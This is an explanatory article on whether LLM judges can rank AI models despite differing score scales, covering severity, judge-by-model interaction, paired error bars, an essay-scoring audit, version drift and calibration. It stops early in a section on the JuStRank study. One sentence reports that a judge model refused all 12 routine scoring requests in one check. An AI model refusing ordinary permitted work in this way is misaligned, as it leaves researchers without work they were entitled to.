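# Can LLM judges rank AI models when the judges' scales differ by more than the models do?

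## How judge scores become a ranking, and which errors cancel

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades the answers of other language models. Developers compare their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A few lines of code can grade multiple-choice answers, but not an essay or a legal memo. Human graders are slow and expensive, so many benchmarks with open-ended answers use an LLM judge. The practice took its present form when Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had GPT-4 grade answers to the 80 multi-turn questions of MT-Bench. Even then, they expected a change of judge to shift absolute scores more than pairwise preferences.

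Judges differ in how generous they are, often by more than the models differ in quality. *CyclicJudge* (2026), a study of judge bias, gives mean scores on MT-Bench (a 1–10 scale) of 8.75 for a Gemini model, 8.72 for a GPT model and 8.61 for a Claude model, a range of 0.14 points. Different judges' scores for any one of these models had a standard deviation of roughly 0.6.

Judges can often rank models reliably even when their scales differ by more than the models do. If one judge grades every model, much of the disagreement between judges cancels when the models are compared. The rest remains, and adding more questions won't remove it.

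### From verdicts to a rank

LLM judges commonly use three formats. In the simplest, the judge reads one answer and either scores it on a numerical scale or awards points against a rubric, which is a checklist of what a good answer contains. The model's result is its average score over all the benchmark's questions or tasks, called items. In the correct/incorrect format, the judge compares the answer with a reference solution and accepts or rejects it, and the result is the share of answers accepted. In the preference format, the judge reads two models' answers to the same question and picks the better one or calls a tie.

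A win rate is enough to rank two models from pairwise preferences. When there are many models, some will have faced weaker opponents than others, so analysts usually fit a Bradley–Terry model. It gives each AI model a strength, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their strengths. Elo ratings, used in chess, express the same idea in different units.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses all three formats. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a judge that awards rubric points on HealthBench (medical conversations), another that checks answers against a key on HLE-Diamond (1,000 open-ended questions on reasoning and knowledge), and a panel of judges that picks winners on GDPval-AA (office tasks that end in a finished file).

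Whatever the format, the last step is to sort the results, which discards the distances between them. On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, the top three models have Elo ratings of 1866, 1857 and 1856. By the conventional Elo formula, a nine-point lead means winning about 51 comparisons in 100. Each rating has a 95% confidence interval of about 26 points either way, a range that would contain the true value in 95% of repetitions of the test. Arena, a leaderboard that collects human votes, addresses this by showing each model's rank alongside the best and worst ranks that all the models' intervals would allow.

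### What cancels under one judge

To see which errors can disturb the order, write the score that judge j gives model m as a sum:

score(m, j) = quality(m) + severity(j) + interaction(m, j) + noise

Quality is what the benchmark is meant to measure, the average score that a trusted reference would give the model's answers. Severity is how far the judge's average lies below or above that reference, so in this sum it is negative for a harsh judge and positive for a generous one. The judge-by-model interaction is the part of the judge's error that differs from one model to another. Noise is the chance variation that comes from which questions are in the benchmark and from differences between runs.

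Educational researchers have used sums like this since the 1970s to separate a pupil's ability from the examiner's harshness. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats the model as the examinee, the prompt as the test item and the judge as the rater. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, uses a longer sum that also has separate terms for the items.

Now subtract B's score from A's, with the same judge for both:

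score(A, j) − score(B, j) = [quality(A) − quality(B)] + [interaction(A, j) − interaction(B, j)] + [difference in noise]

The severity of judge j was in both scores, so it has gone. It doesn't matter whether it was half a point or thirty.

Take two models and two judges. The last column is an alternative version of judge 2.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 2 with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 82 | 75 | 74 |
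| Model B | 80 | 73 | 76 |
| A minus B | +2 | +2 | −2 |

Judge 2 scores both models 7 points lower than judge 1 does. This difference in average score between two judges who grade the same answers is the scale offset. It is more than three times the gap between the models, but it doesn't change the ranking, because A leads by 2 points under either judge.

If judge 2 instead grades A and judge 1 grades B, A gets 75 and B gets 80. B leads by 5 because the 7-point offset between the judges is larger than A's true lead of 2. If the judges swap models, A leads by 9, so neither assignment gives a useful comparison of the models.

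In the last column, one judge grades both models and the order still flips. Judge 2 gives A 74 and B 76, so if A really is 2 points better, the interaction has contributed −4 to the gap. The scale offset doesn't reveal the flip, since it is 6, slightly smaller than in the harmless case. Averaging the two judges doesn't settle the order either, because both models get exactly 78. Finding out which judge is right requires a reference beyond these four scores, usually human labels.

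### The same argument for preferences

A judge that compares two answers has no opportunity to be harsh to one model on Monday and generous to another on Tuesday, because both answers are in front of it in the same call. Severity therefore never enters. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* writes the chance that A beats B as a function of this sum:

strength(A) − strength(B) + position bias + affinity(A) − affinity(B)

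Position bias is a preference for whichever answer comes first (or second). Affinity is a judge's tendency to favor a particular model, which is the judge-by-model interaction in different units.

Position bias can be large. In Anand's experiment, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when the same answer came second, and for one system the difference was 25 points. The usual fix is to judge every pair in both orders and average the results, but this doesn't remove affinity.

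Two studies from this autumn give rather different impressions of how much affinity matters in practice. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) gave five judges the same 4,000 pairs of answers from nine models, in both orders. Each pair already had a human vote. They fitted a Bradley–Terry ranking for each judge and compared it with the human ranking using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. Two judges scored 0.89, two scored 0.67, and GPT-6 Luna scored 0.17. Nine models make 36 pairs, so judges with these scores put 2, 6 and 15 pairs of models, respectively, in the opposite order from the human ranking.

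Severity can't explain any of that. Random error could explain some of it, because Han and Kim found that all five figures fall within the range that randomly placed disagreements would produce. Nine models are too few to separate random from systematic disagreement using the ranking alone. But Han and Kim's breakdown by developer points to interaction, since three of the five judges favoured models from their own maker more than human voters did.

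Anand found much less system-by-judge interaction in pairwise comparisons. Four judges compared 12 systems with a fixed baseline on 24 questions. Among the 11 systems with complete data, the variance from this interaction was about a seventieth of the variance between systems. When judges scored MT-Bench answers one at a time on a generic 0–5 rubric, it was between a quarter and two-thirds of the variance between systems, depending on which judges Anand included. So interaction seems to affect preferences less than it affects scores.

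The choice of systems and judges probably explains much of the difference between the studies. Anand's systems ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 mini, which made them easy to rank, although the result held when Anand dropped the oldest models. Han and Kim's panel included one judge whose verdicts barely matched the human votes. Anand's figure also measures agreement among judges without comparing them to human votes, and judges can agree on a wrong ranking.

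### Noise, and what the interval leaves out

To test whether the 2-point gap between A and B under judge 1 is big enough to believe, suppose the benchmark has 500 items, each model's item scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the two models' scores correlate at 0.6 across items.

The standard formulas come from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. The standard error of one model's average, meaning the typical size of its sampling error, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of items: 20/√500, or 0.89. If the two models had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the gap would be

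√(0.89² + 0.89²) = 1.26

But they answered the same questions, and a question that is hard for A tends to be hard for B. Taking the difference item by item removes the difficulty they share. Miller's paired formula subtracts a term for the correlation:

√(0.89² + 0.89² − 2 × 0.6 × 0.89 × 0.89) = 0.80

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the interval for the 2-point gap runs from −0.5 to 4.5 in the unpaired analysis and from 0.4 to 3.6 in the paired one. Only the paired interval excludes zero, so the same data show a statistically significant lead only when the analysis is paired. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends paired analysis from two models to any number.

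A's lead is only narrowly significant. If the true lead is 2 points, a test with 500 items will detect it only about 70% of the time; Miller's sample-size formula requires 628 items to reach the customary 80%. The calculation also assumes that the items are independent, and often they aren't. Reading tests ask many questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage gets several of them wrong. Miller uses a clustered standard error to account for these shared mistakes. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 1.34, compared with 0.44 from the ordinary formula. In the example here, if the standard error were just 28% larger, the interval would reach zero.

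All these formulas assume the judge's scores are correct. Miller models the questions as a random draw from a larger pool and allows for randomness in the model's answers, but not for error in how the judge scores them. That is a problem for interaction, which, unlike severity, does not cancel in the gap. If the judge in the last column of the table graded 5,000 items instead of 500, with the same spread and correlation, the formulas would put the models in the wrong order with a narrow interval, showing B ahead by 2 points, give or take 0.5.

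To reflect whether another judge would agree, the interval needs an extra term. Suppose each model's interaction varies independently from judge to judge, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The two models then add 1² + 1² = 2 to the variance of the gap, which raises its standard error from 0.8 to √(0.64 + 2), or about 1.6. The interval becomes 2 ± 3.2. Even with infinitely many items it would be 2 ± 2.8, because adding items shrinks only the noise term.

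Anand measured this limit by having nine judges score up to 42 systems on items from established benchmarks. With one judge and MT-Bench's full 80 items, the smallest detectable gap was 0.54 points on a 0–5 scale. Anand also collected 17 improvements that published papers had claimed on MT-Bench. All 17 were smaller than this gap, with a median of 0.17 points on the same scale. The study may overstate the limit, because the nine judges included a deliberately weak one and the generic rubric distinguished systems less finely than MT-Bench's own instructions do. But the limit would have to fall by about two-thirds for the median claim to be detectable.

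*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows the same failure in data from Chatbot Arena. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the number of items grew, because they narrowed around an estimate that depended on the choice of judge and prompt. On a safety benchmark, the choice among three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, but that is mostly severity, which cancels in a ranking when one fixed judge scores every model. A further 16.7% came from judges disagreeing about particular answers, and this share includes any judge-by-model interaction.

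### When an offset does damage

A judge's severity cancels out of the ranking only if the same judge scores every model in the comparison and is equally severe with each. Four common situations break this condition or make it irrelevant.

Differences between judges' scales don't cancel when the models being compared are graded by different judges. This can happen when a developer grades a new model with one judge and copies the competitors' scores from papers that used another. Benchmarks that divide the grading among several judges run the same risk, which is why, on one of its tests, Artificial Analysis always uses the same judge for a given rubric check.

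Judge drift, a change in how a judge scores the same answers, can also unintentionally mix scores from different judges on a leaderboard, for instance after a version update. Suppose judge 1 gave model A a score of 82 last spring. Judge 2 has since replaced it and gives 78 to a new model C, which is 3 points better than A. C is then listed 4 points below A despite being the better model. Artificial Analysis (2026) avoided this in August by publishing updated scores for all its models when it replaced the judges on three tests. In that update, which also revised a fourth test, most models moved by less than a point on the overall index, but one rose by 2.7.

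A judge's severity can change a pass/fail decision even when it leaves the ranking unchanged. If a company will deploy any model that scores 78 or more, A and B both pass under judge 1 and both fail under judge 2. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) distinguishes ranking answers from placing them on an absolute scale. The paper is a tutorial on generalizability theory, the educational method behind the additive model. Errors that reorder the answers matter for both uses, while severity matters only for the absolute scale. In Kishore's example, one judge with one prompt has a reliability of 0.74 for ranking and 0.67 for absolute scores, where 1 would mean no error. The data are simulated, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but don't show how large the effect is with real judges.

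The last situation is an offset that varies with the model or with quality. Variation by model is the interaction already described, and its best-known example is a judge's bias toward its own developer's models. Variation with quality is often scale compression, where a judge uses a narrower range than the reference, so real differences shrink. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges score pairs of answers in which one was known to be worse. On a 1–10 scale, two of the stronger judges gave the worse answers an average between 7 and 8, which left little room to score the better answers higher.

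Compression alone doesn't change the order of the models. If a judge halves every difference, A's 2-point lead over B becomes a 1-point lead. But run-to-run noise may not shrink with it, and if the standard error stays at 0.8, the 95% interval for the lead now includes zero. Correct/incorrect marking also compresses differences whenever the judge makes mistakes. A judge that accepts one in ten wrong answers, and makes no other error, turns true scores of 80 and 60 into 82 and 64, because the weaker model has more wrong answers that could be accepted. How far the gap shrinks depends on the share of correct answers the judge accepts (its sensitivity) and the share of incorrect answers it rejects (its specificity).

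### Changing the scale changes the scores

A judge's scores also depend on the scale it is given. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had six judges score the same answers on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, then converted the scores to a range from 0 to 1. If the scale changed only the units, the converted scores would match. The paper measured agreement by intraclass correlation, which is 1 for identical scores and falls when answers change order or when one set of scores is higher than the other. The average across judges was 0.95 for ToxiGen, a set of statements to rate for toxicity, and 0.74 for MT-Bench, where judges ranged from 0.48 for a small Mistral model to 0.87 for a Llama model.

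Some of the mismatch is presumably run-to-run variation, because the judges sampled their outputs with a fair amount of randomness. The study compared scores of individual answers, so it doesn't show how often changing the scale would reorder whole models. Still, the mismatch means that it isn't safe to put the same judge's scores out of 5 and out of 10 in one table after a simple conversion.

No scale is clearly the best one to standardise on. Agreement with the average of 12 human raters on 150 items was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. On MT-Bench alone, agreement was highest on 0–10.

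Girrbach and colleagues found that moving from a 1–5 to a 1–10 scale reduced ties but reversed more pairs relative to GPT-4's preferences. On the 1–5 scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge scored the preferred answer higher in 50% of pairs, tied 43% and reversed 7%. On the 1–10 scale, it got 61% right, tied 27% and reversed 12%.

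## Twelve judges scoring the same essays

The additive model represents each judge's severity as a single number. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) examined how large that number gets by having 12 LLM judges score 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English, at least three times each. The audit took 110,571 calls and cost about $460.

The judges scored essays rather than AI models, with each essay standing in for a single benchmark answer. Much of what the audit measures also applies in kind to scoring models, namely how far apart judges' averages lie, how much a new version of a judge moves them, and what repeated calls and calibration can fix. The audit can't measure the judge-by-model interaction, because nothing in the data corresponds to a model. Students wrote all the essays, so no judge could favour its own developer's writing, and each score is for a single essay rather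 than a writer's average over many answers. The audit can therefore show how large the offsets between judges are, but not how often two judges would rank AI models differently.

### The essays and the judges

The main set is 977 practice essays for the ENEM, the exam that most Brazilian universities use for admission. The original collection, *Essay-BR* (Marinho, Anchiêta and Moura, 2021), came from two websites where experts grade students' work by the exam's criteria. Each of the five criteria, such as grammar and the use of evidence, is scored from 0 to 200 in steps of 40, so the total runs from 0 to 1000. In the real exam, at least two reviewers grade every essay, and a third joins if they differ by more than 80 points. The collection has only one set of scores per essay and no record of who gave them, so the human score is uncertain. The distances between judges don't depend on it,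 though. Their order and spread stayed the same when Sunkavalli measured severity from the judges' own average instead of the human score.

The other 1,400 essays come from ASAP, a collection of American school essays from a 2012 competition in automated scoring. Two trained raters scored each essay independently, so disagreement among the LLM judges can be compared with disagreement between humans.

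The judges were six Claude models from Anthropic, three Nova models from Amazon, two Llama models from Meta and one Qwen model, all reached through Amazon's Bedrock platform. They returned only scores and could not reason first. Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable partway through the study, so only 11 judges scored the English essays. Both essay collections are public, so a judge might have seen them in training. Sunkavalli asked the judges to continue essays from their opening 150 words and found no sign of memorised text, although this is a weak test.

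Sunkavalli preregistered the audit, filing its hypotheses and decision rules before collecting data. The file was in version control that Sunkavalli manages, and the copy in a public repository dates from after collection, so the evidence for this timing is the author's own records. The tests of remedies came later and were exploratory.

### Why correlation misses severity

On the ENEM essays, the most generous judge averaged 30 points above the human score and the harshest averaged 189 below, a spread of 219 points. Spread over five criteria, that is 44 points each, more than a full step on the 40-point grid. Yet every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56. Half of the panel is enough to show that the two measures are unrelated:

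| Judge | Average difference from human score | Correlation with human score | Typical error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 183 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | 165 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 170 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 216 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 216 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 243 |

Of the 12 judges, Opus 4.6 had the highest correlation and Nova Lite the lowest, but their severities differed by only one point. Llama 4 Maverick and Sonnet 4.6 had the same correlation despite a 149-point difference in severity.

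The formula for the correlation explains this. If h is an essay's human score and g the judge's score, then

r = Σ(h − mean h)(g − mean g) / √[Σ(h − mean h)² × Σ(g − mean g)²]

The correlation r uses the judge's scores only as distances from the judge's own average. Subtracting 189 points from every score lowers the average by 189 too, so every distance stays the same. Halving all the distances doesn't change r either, because the numerator and the denominator both halve. A judge's severity and a uniform compression of the judge's scale therefore have no effect on the correlation. The same cancellation keeps them from changing a ranking made by one fixed judge.

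Researchers who study essay scoring often prefer quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises each mismatch by the square of its size. Scoring consistently too high or too low reduces a judge's kappa. The judges' kappas ranged from 0.18 to 0.38, but you can't tell from a kappa of 0.30 whether a judge is 30 points too generous or 190 too harsh.

The correlations look low partly because the human scores are noisy. On the four sets of English essays, the best judge for each set correlated with one trained rater at 0.51 to 0.69, while a second trained rater correlated with the first at 0.62 to 0.77. On one set, the best judge correlated better with the first rater than the second rater did. By this measure, some judges rank essays almost as well as trained raters do.

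The judges differed in severity far more than the two trained human raters did. The raters' averages differed by 0.7% to 1.0% of the score range, while the judges' averages covered 15% to 33% of it. That comparison is a little unfair, since the range across 11 judges will usually exceed the gap between two raters. Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, which removes most of the problem, and the judges' severities still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the humans'. All 11 judges were harsher than the humans on all four English sets.

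A judge's severity also varies from one set of essays to another and with the scoring instructions, so one can't simply look it up. Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest judge in Portuguese but only the sixth harshest in English. Llama 3.3, the one generous judge in Portuguese, scored English essays lower than the humans did, by an average of 19% of the scoring range. On the same Portuguese essays, asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones changed some judges' severity by as much as 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores.

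Rewording the rubric changed the order of the 11 judges by severity more in English than in Portuguese. Kendall's tau was 0.89 in Portuguese, which means about 3 of 55 pairs swapped places, and 0.56 in English, or about 12 pairs. An offset measured with one rubric may therefore be wrong for another, even when the two mean the same thing.

### Which errors shrink with more data

Sunkavalli split the variance of the ENEM total scores into six parts. The standard deviations below are the square roots of the published variances. The last two columns are for one judge's average over many essays, which is the closest equivalent to a model's benchmark score.

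| Source of variation | Share of variance | Standard deviation (points) | Shrinks with more essays? | Shrinks with more calls per essay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay topic | 3.5% | 29 | Only with more topics | No |
| Essays on the same topic | 56.7% | 117 | Yes | No |
| Judge severity | 16.7% | 64 | No | No |
| Judge by topic | 1.0% | 16 | Only with more topics | No |
| Judge by essay | 14.3% | 59 | Yes, if unrelated across essays | No |
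| Replication | 7.8% | 43 | Yes | Yes |

Most of the variance comes from real differences between essays, which a scoring system should pick up. The exact shares might differ for an ordinary batch of essays, because this sample covered only eight topics and Sunkavalli chose essays across the range of human scores.

Scoring more essays or making more calls to a judge does not reduce its severity. A judge that is 64 points too harsh on average will still average 64 points too harsh over ten thousand essays. Averaging the scores of several judges or calibrating against human scores does reduce severity.

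The judge-by-essay part is how much higher or lower a judge scores a particular essay than the judge's overall severity would predict. Most of this deviation recurs when the same judge scores the essay again, so repeated scoring does little to reduce it. Averaging over essays reduces it, provided that the judge's deviations are unrelated from one essay to the next. With 500 essays, a standard deviation of 59 points shrinks to 59/√500, or about 2.6 points.

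For AI models that condition often fails, because a judge that dislikes one model's style may mark down nearly every answer from it. Essays by separate students can't reveal this judge-by-model interaction, but Anand's data on AI systems can. With one judge and an unlimited number of questions, the reliability of the ranking approaches

variance between systems / (variance between systems + system-by-judge variance)

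Among six current judges on MT-Bench, with a generic rubric, a single judge's reliability can't exceed 0.798, however many questions it scores. Five judges can reach the customary 0.8 with 30 questions if each scores every answer three times. On matched data from eight judges, Anand found that replacing the generic rubric with MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers raised the single-judge limit from 0.623 to 0.798 and cut the number of judges needed from 18 to 3.

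### Consistent but not accurate

Many developers run a judge several times and average the results. In the table above, this shrinks only the 7.8%. Sunkavalli measured a judge's self-consistency with a coefficient called dependability:

dependability = essay variance / (essay variance + replication variance / number of calls)

Nine of the 12 judges reached 0.80 with one call, and the other three needed two. But the formula leaves out severity and the judge-by-essay part, so a judge can score 1.0 and still be wrong about every essay.

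Adding the judge-by-essay variance to the denominator lowers the reliability estimates. For essays on the same topic, the audit's figures then imply a reliability of 0.72 for one call to one judge, 0.78 for five calls, and 0.80 for unlimited calls. One call to each of three judges gives 0.88 and costs less than five calls to one judge. In Kishore's simulated data, reliability similarly rises from 0.74 with one call to 0.78 with five calls to the same model, and to 0.87 with one call to each of three models.

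Much of the inconsistency came from the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's output is. Sunkavalli ran the judges at a temperature of 0.7. Lowering it to zero removed between 38% and 100% of the replication variance, depending on the judge. It barely changed how severe the judges were, since average scores moved by no more than 9 points out of 1000.

Repeated calls can also agree because the service relaying them returns a stored copy of an earlier response instead of asking the judge again. This happened with 99.8% of the repeat calls in Anand's first attempt, and would have made the judges look almost perfectly consistent to anyone who didn't notice it.

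To test accuracy, Sunkavalli compared the judges' errors with the disagreement between the two trained raters on each English set. Both were measured as root-mean-square error (RMSE), which gives extra weight to large misses. The best judge's error was larger than the raters' disagreement on three of the four sets (0.85 against 0.63, 0.69 against 0.52 and 3.54 against 1.88) and slightly smaller on the fourth (2.63 against 2.74). The preregistration hadn't specified how many sets a judge had to win, so Sunkavalli took the stricter reading and counted the accuracy hypothesis as unsupported.

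Agreement among several judges doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Kishore gave every simulated judge a bias towards long answers, worth 0.23 points on a 0–5 scale for each standard deviation of length. The judges still did well on the usual checks of reliability and agreement with humans. The bias appeared only when Kishore tested whether the gap between judge and human scores grew with length.

Extra calls are more useful when each one scores a different criterion. When a judge gives five sub-scores in one call, a general impression may influence all of them, an error educational researchers call the halo effect. In six of the cheaper judges, giving each criterion its own call lowered the median halo measure from 0.31 to 0.16, although one judge didn't improve.

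It is still unclear whether judges show more halo than people do. The preregistered comparison suggested that they might, but it compared judges' scores on Portuguese essays with human scores on English essays. When Sunkavalli compared both on the same English essays and criteria, no judge showed more halo than the more affected of the two human raters.

### Does severity change which judge looks best?

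The audit tested a ranking of the judges themselves, by their agreement with humans. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's offset on each of the five criteria from one half of the ENEM essays, subtracted those offsets from the scores on the other half, and rounded the results to permitted values. Sunkavalli then compared the judges' order by weighted kappa before and after the correction.

Adjusting for severity reversed the order of 16 of the 66 pairs of judges. To test whether chance could explain these reversals, Sunkavalli shuffled the corrections among the judges many times and recorded the largest reversal in each shuffle. An observed reversal had to exceed 0.107 in kappa to stand out at the 95% level. The largest was 0.029, so none was distinguishable from chance.

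The test could easily have missed small effects. The kappas of all 12 judges lay within a band of 0.20, and a reversal had to be about half that size to count. The top five judges on the test half were within 0.031 of each other, so the test could hardly have detected a reordering among them, which is what someone choosing a judge would care about.

RMSE counts a judge's full offset as error, and it gives a different result. The square of the RMSE is the square of the average offset plus the square of the error that remains without it. For Sonnet 4.6, 243² is about 189² + 153², so removing the offset reduces its error from 243 points, the largest of the 12 judges, to about 153, the smallest. Llama 3.3 has little offset, so its error only falls from 183 to about 180, which is then the largest. This calculation uses the audit's averages and doesn't test significance, and a judge can also have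 a low remaining error because it keeps its scores close together. But a developer who picks the judge with the smallest raw error may be choosing it for its small offset, when simple subtraction would correct a larger one.

None of this is evidence about rankings of AI models, and the null result doesn't show that judges agree on which model is better.

### When severity depends on quality

Using a single offset assumes that a judge is equally harsh on weak and strong work. That assumption appeared to be badly wrong for the ENEM essays. Judges averaged 62 points above the human score on the weakest fifth and 216 points below it on the strongest fifth, which looks like severe scale compression.

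Part of this pattern is regression to the mean, which would appear even with perfect judges. Human scores are partly luck, so the essays with the highest human scores include many that a human overrated. A second opinion will tend to be lower for those essays and higher for the lowest-scored ones.

Each English essay had two human scores, so Sunkavalli could check the pattern by grouping essays on the first rater's score and measuring how far the judges' scores were from the second rater's. Chance errors in the second rater's scores didn't affect the grouping, so they couldn't create the pattern. A negative slope then means that a judge becomes harsher, relative to the humans, as quality rises.

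The compression persisted on two of the four sets. All 11 judges had negative slopes on both, with medians of −0.72 on a 5-point range and −3.28 on a 12-point range, while the same comparison between the two humans gave positive slopes. The third set showed no such pattern. On the fourth, which consists of long narratives, the median slope was +2.04 on a 25-point range, so judges became less harsh as quality rose. Compression is real on some tasks, but the ENEM figures are an upper limit on its size.

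*LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern at the bottom of the scale, where GPT and Llama models without special training tended to score short or underdeveloped essays higher than human raters did.

Uneven compression can change the order of two averages, which uniform compression can't. Suppose that every answer from model A deserves 60, while half of model B's answers deserve 90 and half deserve 40. B is better on average, by 65 to 60. If a judge scores the 90s as 75 and everything else correctly, B's average falls to 57.5 and A moves ahead, although the judge still puts any two individual answers in the right order. The audit has no data on how often this happens to AI models, but the risk would be for models that are very good on some questions and poor on others.

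### Five changes of version

The panel included five pairs of older and newer judges. In four pairs, both judges came from the same product line, and the fifth paired Llama 3.3 with Llama 4. A positive shift in the table means the newer judge gave higher scores.

| Change | Shift in average score | Change in weighted kappa (90% interval) | Correlation before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 | 0.51, 0.51 |
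| Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 | 0.51, 0.53 |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 | 0.55, 0.56 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 | 0.47, 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 | 0.50, 0.53 |

To test whether the shifts could be due to chance, Sunkavalli took the difference between the two versions' scores on each essay and flipped its sign at random. If the version made no difference, plus and minus would be equally likely, and the flipped data would produce average shifts as large as the real ones. All five real shifts were larger than those from 99% of the random flips, even after correcting for testing five pairs at once.

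The shifts between versions had no consistent direction. Sonnet became more generous in one update and much harsher in the next, so a product line's past versions are a poor guide to how its next one will score. On a 0-to-100 leaderboard, the larger Sonnet shift would equal 13 points, several times the usual gap between neighbouring models.

Sunkavalli had predicted "silent drift", in which severity moves while agreement with humans stays the same. But agreement, measured by weighted kappa, clearly changed in four of the five cases, and the Llama result was inconclusive. Someone checking only correlation would have seen no sign of a problem, because correlation never fell, and it rose slightly at the step where Sonnet became 133 points harsher.

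These changes are all between judges with different names, so they don't show that providers alter a model without renaming it. They also include the effects of any changes to the system that serves the model. A shift measured on essays may be a different size on benchmark answers. Later experiments address this by changing judge versions while ranking AI models.

### Calibration and pass marks

The simplest remedy is to collect essays with human scores, estimate the judge's average offset from those scores, and subtract it from every later score. Sunkavalli calls these anchor essays, and repeated the procedure on 200 random splits of the ENEM data, measuring the error on 400 other essays each time.

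Without calibration, the judges' average RMSE was 191 points. It fell to 167 with 10 anchor essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. The first ten essays gave about three-quarters of the improvement that a hundred did, which makes sense because the method estimates only one number. The remaining error comes mostly from disagreement about particular essays and error in the human scores.

More complex corrections helped little. Linear equating, which matches both the average and spread of the judge's scores to those of the human scores, reached 154 with 100 essays, but its uncertainty range overlapped heavily with that of the simple offset. Equipercentile equating, which matches the two sets of scores percentile by percentile, did worse at 178. It can in principle correct for a judge whose severity varies with essay quality, but 100 essays were too few to estimate so many percentiles.

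Calibration matters most where a score triggers a decision. Sunkavalli applied a pass mark of 600 points to Nova Lite, the harshest of the cheap judges, and found that 56% of all essays passed on the human score but failed on the judge's. The figure is so high because many essays score at or just above the pass mark. In the original collection by Marinho and colleagues, the three most common totals were 600, 680 and 720, together about a third of the essays, and a judge that takes off 148 points would fail all three.

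Adjusting the judge's scores by an offset from 100 anchor essays cut wrongful fails from 56% to 10% but raised wrongful passes from 1% to 16%, so the judge still misclassified about a quarter of the essays. Sunkavalli concluded that no judge in the panel was fit to make pass/fail decisions alone, even after calibration. On one English set, uncalibrated judges wrongly failed between 11% and 86% of essays by the second rater's standard, with a median of 66%. The first human rater wrongly failed 4% by the same standard.

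Calibration helps rankings when scores come from different judges. If a school had graded essays with Sonnet 4.5 one year and Sonnet 4.6 the next, scores would have fallen by 133 points even if the students wrote equally well. Calibrating each version on 100 essays removed this false decline on average, but any single calibration could still be off by about 13 points in either direction. That error equals 1.3 points on a 0–100 scale, which is small for a school report but as large as many leads on a leaderboard.

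### A 20-essay monitor

Detecting a change of judge, unlike correcting for one, requires no human scores. Sunkavalli kept an anchor set of essays and ran a paired t-test on the scores from the judge's two versions. With 20 essays, the test detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. When nothing had changed, it raised a false alarm in 4% to 6% of runs.

With 20 essays, the test missed the smallest shift, the 19 points between the two Opus versions, too often to be reliable. The differences on individual essays had standard deviations of 47 to 104 points across pairs. Even at 47, the average of 20 differences has a standard error of 47/√20, or 10.5 points, so a shift of 19 is less than two standard errors. With 100 essays, the standard error drops to 4.7, and the test detected the Opus shift 99% of the time. The size of an anchor set should therefore depend on the smallest shift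 that would matter, which may be very small for a close leaderboard.

Tracking the judge's agreement with humans worked less well. A monitor based on weighted kappa detected the 133-point Sonnet shift 77% of the time with 20 essays and 93% of the time with 50. It also needs human scores, and it doesn't show the direction or size of the shift.

The paired test suits a single, known change of version, while continuous checking requires sequential methods that control false alarms over repeated tests. The paired test also requires scores from the old version. Sunkavalli had a set of 12 essays for routine checks, and in one check Sonnet 4 refused all 12 requests. After that, only the saved Sonnet 4 scores were available for comparison.

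## Forty-eight judges ranking 63 models

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) tested whether judges put AI models in the right order. Forty-eight judges scored 63 models' answers to the same 500 prompts, producing about 1.5 million scores. The study then turned each judge's scores into a ranking of the models and compared it with a ranking from human votes.

The models are now old. The judges included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, and most of the ranked models date from 2023 and 2024. The method is still instructive because it separately measures how much a judge exaggerates the gaps between models, which barely affects their order, and how much it favours particular models, which does change the order. The best judges ordered about 91% of pairs of models the way human voters did.

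### From scores to a ranking

The 500 prompts come from Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. Eight of the 48 judges were reward models, which output a single quality score and which developers mostly use to train other models. The other 40 were ten LLMs, each in four formats:

- Numeric: the judge scores an answer from 0 to 100.
- Verbal: the judge picks one of five labels from "Very Bad" to "Very Good", which count as 1 to 5.
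- Yes/no: the judge says whether the answer is good, and the score is the probability it assigns to "yes" rather than "no".
- Anchor: the judge compares the answer with GPT-4-0314's answer to the same prompt, on a scale from −2 to +2.

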